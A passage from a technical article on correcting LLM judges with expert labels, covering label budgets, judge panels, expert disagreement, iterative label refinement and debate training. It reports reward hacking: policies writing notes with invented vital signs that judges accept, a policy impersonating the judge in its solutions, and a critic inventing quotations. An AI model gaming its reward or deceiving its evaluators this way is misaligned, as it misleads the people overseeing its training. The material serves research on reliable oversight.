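In this example, correcting with sensitivity and specificity gives a worse estimate than using the physician's labels alone. Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 = 0.6 magnifies every error in the two estimated rates. For a random sample of labels, the correction beats the physician's labels alone only if ρ² is above 0.5, and here it is 0.375. Under Dorner and colleagues' conditions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the correction can't beat expert labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that human labels alone had lower variance than the correction for all seven judges they tried. The correction did better on AlpacaEval, which is easier for the judge.

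Unlike the residual estimator, the sensitivity–specificity correction allows the labelled notes to have a different pass rate from the notes being assessed. Suppose another model writes good notes 80% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge passes 78% of that model's notes. The correction gives the right answer, (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80%. The residual estimator subtracts the ten-point error measured on the first model's notes and gives 68%.

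Training can change the judge's error rates, which the correction assumes are fixed. Suppose the trained policy still writes good notes only half the time, but all its bad notes now contain invented vital signs that the judge accepts. The judge passes 95% of the notes, and the correction, using the old specificity of 0.7, estimates that 108% are good. The developers would cap this at 100%, when the true figure is 50%. They need new expert labels for each version of the policy they want to assess.

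### Fitting a correction

A correction with more parameters can follow the expert's scores more closely, but it also follows the random variation in them. When a correction with k parameters is fitted by least squares to n labels, and k is much smaller than n, errors in the fitted parameters increase the expected squared error on new outputs by a fraction of about k/n. With 40 labels, a straight line (k = 2) adds about 5%, and a formula with ten parameters adds about 25%. A formula with 40 parameters could reproduce all 40 labels exactly, including the physician's small scoring errors, and be useless on new notes.

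By contrast, a simple formula stops improving once there are enough labels to determine its few parameters, even if the true relationship is curved.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared a simple and a flexible correction on the same data. The simple one was a Bayesian straight line, which starts by assuming that the judge's scores are roughly right and adjusts that assumption to fit the labels. The flexible one was a neural flow, a small neural network that gradually moves each score to its corrected value. The labels were GPT-4's scores for 1,700 answers, with 200 of them reserved for testing. Morandi made an artificial judge by distorting those scores with a curve that no straight line could undo.

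| Correction | Labels | Average error, in points on a 1–5 scale | Mismatch in the distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

The last column is the KL divergence between the corrected scores and GPT-4's. With 1,500 labels, the flow was better on both measures. With 100, the straight line matched the distribution better, but the flow had a slightly lower average error. The straight line's advantage may be due to chance, because the flow was run only once. When Morandi repeated the straight-line fit with 50 random seeds, its average KL divergence with 100 labels was 0.060, about the same as the flow's single result.

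The evidence is firmer that labels beyond the first 100 would have improved the straight-line fit very little. Morandi estimates that 30 to 50 would have been enough. If the fitted slope could plausibly be below 0.3, the judge's scores barely follow the expert's, and developers should fix the judge's instructions before collecting more labels to fit the line.

For training, the extra 1,400 labels would buy very little, because neither correction changes the order of the judge's scores.

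### Adding judges to a panel

Developers sometimes combine several judges, hoping the judges' errors will cancel out. Each added judge provides more information, but the number of expert labels needed to use it depends on how developers combine the verdicts.

The most flexible method is a table that records, for each pattern of verdicts, the share of labelled pairs in which people preferred answer A. Seven judges that each choose answer A or B can produce 2⁷ = 128 patterns, or 2,187 if ties are allowed. With 100 labels, most patterns would have no labelled pairs. A weighted vote of the same seven judges has only eight parameters, one weight per judge and a constant.

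Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared the two approaches with seven judges on four datasets, using 20 to 800 labels to fit each combination. Simple methods, such as averages and weighted votes, had a lower error than the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. On LLMBar, the table was slightly better with 20 labels, but with 300 the simple methods had an error of 0.186, compared with 0.203 for the table. Choosing and testing the panels required additional labels, 200 in the case of LLMBar.

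The table was better when the judges' verdicts were informative only in combination. In one artificial test, changing any one of six verdicts reversed the correct answer, so no weighted vote could work. With 16 labels, 77% of the test cases had a pattern of verdicts that didn't appear in the labeled cases. Once there were enough labels to cover every pattern, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061.

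Another judge is therefore worth adding to a table only if it lowers the error on held-out labels and few new outputs have patterns that are absent from the labelled outputs. Developers can check for missing patterns by running the judges on new outputs, which requires no more expert labels.

A weighted vote can use many more judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) estimated a single reliability for each judge, combined the votes and calibrated the result. On all four benchmarks, using all the judges gave better probabilities than using only the five most accurate. On JudgeBench, which had 38 judges and about 175 labels for fitting, the log loss (which penalises confident mistakes) was 0.016 with all judges and 0.019 with the best five. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time can help, because reversing its votes makes it right 70% of the time.

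For a developer with a few dozen labels, a plain average of the judges is the safest choice, since it needs no labels to fit. Neither study trained a policy against a panel of judges.

### Rare errors

For rare errors, the number of labels needed depends mainly on where developers draw the outputs from, as described in the section on choosing outputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, developers need 299 labels if it affects 1% of the outputs, but only five if it affects half.

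The savings in expert labels shown for evaluation do not carry over to training. The effective-label formula measures how well a judge helps estimate an average, and a rare fault hardly affects an average. In an earlier example, half of the base model's notes were plain, 49% were better and 1% had a serious fault that the judge rewarded. The correlation between judge and expert was 0.83, so the judge would make each expert label worth about 3.3 labels for estimating the base model's quality. Yet ideal training against the same judge at β = 4 would produce serious faults in 52% of notes.

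Training against a judge that reduces the cost of evaluation by two-thirds can therefore still ruin a policy. Developers can't use the formula to calculate how many labels would make the judge safe to train against, and none of the studies of effective labels described here trained a policy.

### Budgets in published experiments

The experiments that did train a policy used from eight labels to nearly 10,000:

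| Study | Expert labels | Who supplied them | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandapanthula and colleagues, clinical notes | 8 per run | GPT-5.6 Terra | Rewritten rubric | 1.0% of notes had three or more invented vital signs with envelope labels, 19.8% with base-model labels |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, maths | 1,024 | Answer key | Platt fit | 76.8% accuracy, against 76.9% for training on the answer key |
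| Pham and colleagues, images | 1,250 | People | Corrected DPO loss | About as good as 5,000 human labels on one of two datasets |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, maths | About 1,500 | Known answers | Corrected GRPO reward | Accuracy of 59.2%, up from 52.5% |
| Ye and Benton, stories | About 3,000 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Updated rubrics | Up to 35% of the possible gain, against 8% uncorrected |
| Ye and Benton, stories | About 7,500 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Judge fine-tuned on critiques | About 80% of the possible gain |
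| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, chatbot responses | About 9,700 | People, from an existing dataset | Human labels for disputed pairs | Win rate of 58.1%, against 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone |

The label counts are hard to compare because the labels contain different amounts of information. Each of Terra's eight labels came with written reasons, whereas a mark from an answer key shows only whether one answer was right. The results also differ in kind, since the eight labels mainly prevented damage while Ye and Benton's thousands of labels brought a large improvement.

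The smallest budget also excludes the labels that showed the method worked. Terra scored another 192 notes at each stage of training. A company with only eight physician reviews could rewrite its rubric but wouldn't know whether the new one was better.

### Dividing 200 reviews

Suppose a company can pay a physician for 200 reviews of clinical notes. At ten minutes each, they would take about 33 hours. The company has already trained a judge-optimised model and plans to rewrite the rubric once, then train the base model against the corrected judge. This is one reasonable way to divide the reviews:

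| Purpose | Reviews | Notes to label |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rubric | 60 | 40 from the judge-optimised model, 20 from the base model |
| Choosing between the old rubric and one or two new ones | 20 | Judge-optimised model |
| Testing the chosen rubric once | 40 | Half from each model |
| Checking the policy during training | 80 | 20 at each of four checks |

Forty notes from the judge-optimised model have an 87% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of its notes. The 20 base-model notes can reveal good writing that the judge undervalues. The physicians' scores for these notes also provide a starting score for the policy, because they stay valid after the developers have used them to rewrite the rubric.

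The final test is less precise. If the new rubric agrees with the physician on 80% of the 40 notes, the 95% margin of error is about ±12 points. The test could detect a rubric that fails badly, but it couldn't reliably distinguish two rubrics whose agreement rates differ by five points.

Every check could use the same 20 consultations as the base-model notes. If the physician's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, and scores for two notes on the same consultation have a correlation of 0.5, the change in the average score would then have a standard error of about 3.4 points. The company could stop training when the average has fallen by more than seven points. If quality never changed, the chance of any false alarm across the four checks would be at most about 7%.

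In the clinical experiment, quality fell by nearly nine points with base-model labels, a drop that one check would detect about 70% of the time. The physician should also look for specific faults, which can be easier to spot than a drop in the average. By the 64th update, 15% of the notes had three or more invented vital signs, so a check of 20 notes would have a 96% chance of including at least one such note.

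These 80 reviews are 40% of the 200 available, but only they cover what the policy writes after the correction. If the company keeps the version with the highest score at any check, that score will probably be too high, for the same reason that the best of several rubrics looks better than it is. To report the finished model's quality, the company would need new reviews beyond the 200.

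## When the experts disagree or are wrong

Recalibration moves a judge towards its labels, so errors in the labels limit how good the judge can become. If physicians make occasional mistakes, fitting to many labels averages most of them out. If they disagree for good reasons, the developers have to decide whose view the judge should learn. But if every physician overlooks the same fault in the responses, the recalibrated judge learns to overlook it too, and training against that judge can then produce more responses with the fault.

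### How often experts agree

In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026), two physicians judged whether chatbot answers to health questions met written criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51.

The best judge was probably about as reliable as one physician, or a little worse. Its agreement with the final labels, which a panel had settled after discussing disputed cases, was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two physicians scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the same labels, though this comparison favours them slightly because their own verdicts helped to determine the labels. The physicians' agreement with each other was only 0.76, but that figure isn't comparable with the judge's 0.85 because it doesn't measure agreement with the final labels.

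Other studies have made similar comparisons on five clinical tasks (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, 2026), professional work such as reports (*GDPval*, 2025), and answers to business cases (*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, 2026).

| Material | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic cases | 92% | 87% |
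| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% |
| Emergency cases | 88% | 91% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% |
| Professional work | 71% | 66% |
| Business cases | 47% | 40% |

Each study defines agreement differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The first five rows show the best of three leading models, which varied by task. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6.

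A judge can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other, so the experts' agreement isn't a ceiling for the judge, although developers often treat it as one. Suppose two physicians' scores correlate at 0.5 because each adds independent random error to the true score. A perfect judge's scores would correlate at 0.71 with one physician's scores and at 0.82 with the average of the two. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, the experts' kappa with each other was 0.40 on the quality they found hardest to judge, while two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. The study warns that this doesn't show the models judged better than the experts, because averaging had removed some of the experts' individual variation.

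### Choosing what the judge should learn

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates careless mistakes from real differences in how people interpret a question. It also points out that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable usually has to pick one, and it proposes letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In a test with five commercial models that rated comments for toxicity, the usual method of comparing each judge with a single label per comment selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the paper's method selected.

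Experts should also be able to decline to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians declined more often as the questions became harder, but seven of nine model judges declined in at most 0.51% of cases. If developers make the physicians give a verdict every time, the labels don't show where the judge should be uncertain.

Suppose ten physicians compare a concise note with a fuller one, and six prefer the concise note. Developers could use one of three targets:

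- **The majority.** The concise note gets 1 and the fuller one 0.
- **The distribution of views.** The notes get 0.6 and 0.4.
- **A named standard.** The hospital's documentation policy decides, even if it favours the fuller note.

If the base model writes both kinds of note equally often, ideal training at β = 8 on the majority's scores makes nearly every note concise, while training on the distribution makes 83% of them concise. Recording how divided the physicians were only makes this difference if the training method uses the size of the gap between the notes' scores. DPO and GRPO don't use it when they compare just two notes.

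A named standard is often the best choice when experts work under different rules. One of the consultations that Hisada and colleagues adapted for Japan came from Brazil, and one criterion required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers met that criterion after a plain translation into Japanese. When physicians approved a version with Japan's number (119), 48 of the 54 met it. Pooling several experts' views without reconciling them can be even worse. One of the original physician-written rubrics awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and also deducted 10 points for it.

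Even one expert's standard can be hard to write down. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. They gave the model each expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine, by up to 13 points. The experts wrote the criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalisations. This study edited the model's weights, and a rubric based on comments about particular outputs may work better. Still, developers should test a new rubric against the expert's scores, not just ask whether the expert approves of the wording.

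### Random and shared errors

Suppose 80% of plain notes are acceptable, but only 30% of notes with a full set of normal findings are, because many of those findings were never checked. Physicians label 50 notes of each kind, and the correction gives each kind a score equal to the share they accept. If they mislabel a random 10% of the notes, a true rate of p appears on average as

$$0.9\,p+0.1\,(1-p)=0.1+0.8\,p$$

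The two rates become 74% and 34%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 40. The order is still right, and GRPO cancels the shrinkage. But the errors add uncertainty, so these 100 labels are about as useful for telling the two kinds apart as 57 labels without errors.

Now suppose the physicians make no random errors but read the notes without the transcripts. None of them can tell which findings are invented, so they accept 90% of the notes with full findings. The table shows the estimated advantage of plain notes, in percentage points with 95% margins, when the true advantage is 50:

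| Labels | 10% random errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 ± 18 | −10 ± 14 |
| 1,000 | 40 ± 6 | −10 ± 4 |
| 10,000 | 40 ± 2 | −10 ± 1 |

When physicians share an error, more labels increase confidence in the wrong answer. Second opinions don't help either if the other physicians also lack the transcripts. If half the notes initially have full findings, ideal training at β = 8 on the shared error would raise that share to 69%, while training on the true rates would cut it to 2%.

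Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards show the same contrast. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), moderate random errors slowed training but had no significant effect on the final result. When the reward accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word, training stalled at a mediocre level when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed when it was "python". *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) compared different errors at the same overall rate. Errors that depended on the policy's answers did much more harm than independent ones, and rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Correcting all the missed rewards helped less than correcting some of the undeserved ones. An expert with little time should therefore look first for bad outputs that the judge accepts.

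Not every systematic error is disastrous. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which wrong answer keys repeated the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Shared errors are a particular risk when models stand in for the experts, as they did in most of the main experiments on recalibration. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality of a literature review, including those where they agreed poorly with experts. It attributes this to a shared preference for polished text. A larger panel of models helps little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used three language-understanding tasks on which many people had labelled each item. The combined verdicts of 32 models matched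 the spread of human answers only about as well as two to four randomly chosen human labels per item would. The researchers estimate that adding any number of similar judges would barely improve the match.

### Tasks that experts may be unable to judge

Giving the physicians the transcripts would solve the problem in the example of the invented findings. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some tasks have no such remedy. It examines a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. Some of that research has no clear test of success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. One example is estimating from a body of studies how likely a new model is to be covertly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies may each look reassuring, but if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, together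 they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Their argument about training has three steps:

1. Training on human approval rewards work that looks correct to reviewers.
2. Training therefore removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
3. The remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, so passing review becomes weaker evidence that the work is correct.

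In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research can't rely on this process, because a mistaken assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. They conclude that direct training on human feedback isn't enough for these tasks.

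The second step applies to recalibration in general. Expert labels remove the judge's errors that experts can see, so the errors the policy can still exploit are disproportionately ones that experts can't see. The harm depends on how many of these errors remain and how hard the policy is trained against the judge. Bowkis and colleagues support their case with examples and did not measure either quantity.

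One reply is that experts can judge many tasks well, but too slowly to supply a reward at every training step. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that people give reliable feedback on writing even though it lacks clear criteria, and that domain experts can easily judge some work that others can't. In GDPval, professionals needed over an hour on average for each comparison, but developers could still collect a few dozen comparisons to correct a judge.

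Buckley and colleagues provide the best evidence that a small number of careful labels can transfer expert judgement. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-32B on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on all five tasks. On the 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored responses to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. The gain was less clear on the emergency cases, where agreement rose but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. Optimising prompts with GEPA on the same labels gave inconsistent results, and lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%.

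These results show that the model learned the physicians' standard, but not that the standard was right. Buckley and colleagues used the tuned judge to score GPT-5 after it had read only 50 or fewer tokens (about 40 words) of a case. Its list of ten possible diagnoses earned credit for the right one in 42% of the published cases. The researchers suggest that the rubrics may reward good guesses instead of clinical reasoning. More scores from the same physicians, using the same rubrics, wouldn't correct this problem.

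The disagreement therefore depends on whether the experts would find the fault with more time and better information. Developers can partly test this by having a few outputs reviewed twice, once at normal speed and once with several hours, the full records and a second specialist. If the slow review often overturns the quick one, careful labels are worth the extra effort. If the two agree, the quick labels may be good, or both reviews may share a blind spot. Developers can tell which only from outside evidence, such as what later happened to the patient.

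### Iterative label refinement

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) looked for a better use of unreliable comparisons. They studied models trained first on written example answers and then on comparisons, with errors in both. Small models supplied the faulty data for maths, database code and safe instruction-following. In a separate test, people supplied it under time pressure.

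DPO improved little or not at all on the model trained on the examples. With a weak KL penalty, it overoptimised the faulty comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors in the examples. DPO did help when the comparisons were always right, so errors in the comparisons were a large part of the problem.

Their alternative uses the comparisons to repair the example answers:

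1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer if the annotator prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the examples per round.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised examples, and repeat.

Each round starts from the original pretrained model, so the annotators' errors don't keep pushing the policy in the same direction. The method beat DPO in all four tests with simulated annotators and in the human test, where workers had one to two minutes to write an answer and at most a minute to compare two. In one case, a worker had described a "random forest" as an unmapped wood, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation of the machine-learning method.

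Ye and colleagues state that the examples improve as long as annotators choose the better answer more than half the time. This also requires good enough new answers. Suppose the new answer is the better one in a share q of the pairs, and the annotator is right with probability p. The net share of pairs that improve is

$$qp-(1-q)(1-p)=p+q-1$$

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, every 100 comparisons produce a net gain of 10 better answers. But if annotators share a blind spot and are right only 20% of the time on some kind of question, 100 comparisons leave 30 more bad answers than before. Iterative refinement can therefore tolerate a lot of random error, but it still spreads errors that annotators share. Performance fell when the researchers replaced examples without any comparison, so removing the annotators isn't a solution. The human test also covers only mistakes made in haste, and people who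 lack time on an easy task may make different mistakes from people who can't do the task at all.

### Debate training

Debate training gives the judge an opponent's criticism of each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The policy, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles. As "Alice" it solved a problem, and as "Bob" it criticised the solution. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, r, and Bob's was 1 − r. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results:

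| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge and the true answers, or about 45%. Its larger benefit came later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak. Without Bob, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. The debate runs may have been more stable partly because they trained more slowly, since they used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

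Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's long critiques won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and shortening its responses, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply then brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge.

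In a further experiment, the researchers trained Bob on fixed solutions, using the true answers as labels. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The correct labels did not change the judge, which remained hard to persuade.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. They propose that people set the rules of the debate and audit its results instead of scoring outputs directly. An audit still requires a way to recognise a bad result. An answer key can do this in maths, but the researchers haven't yet shown that debate works where there is no key. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate would be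 enough for the research tasks they describe, because people would still have to decide how much each piece of evidence matters and how far the pieces depend on one another.
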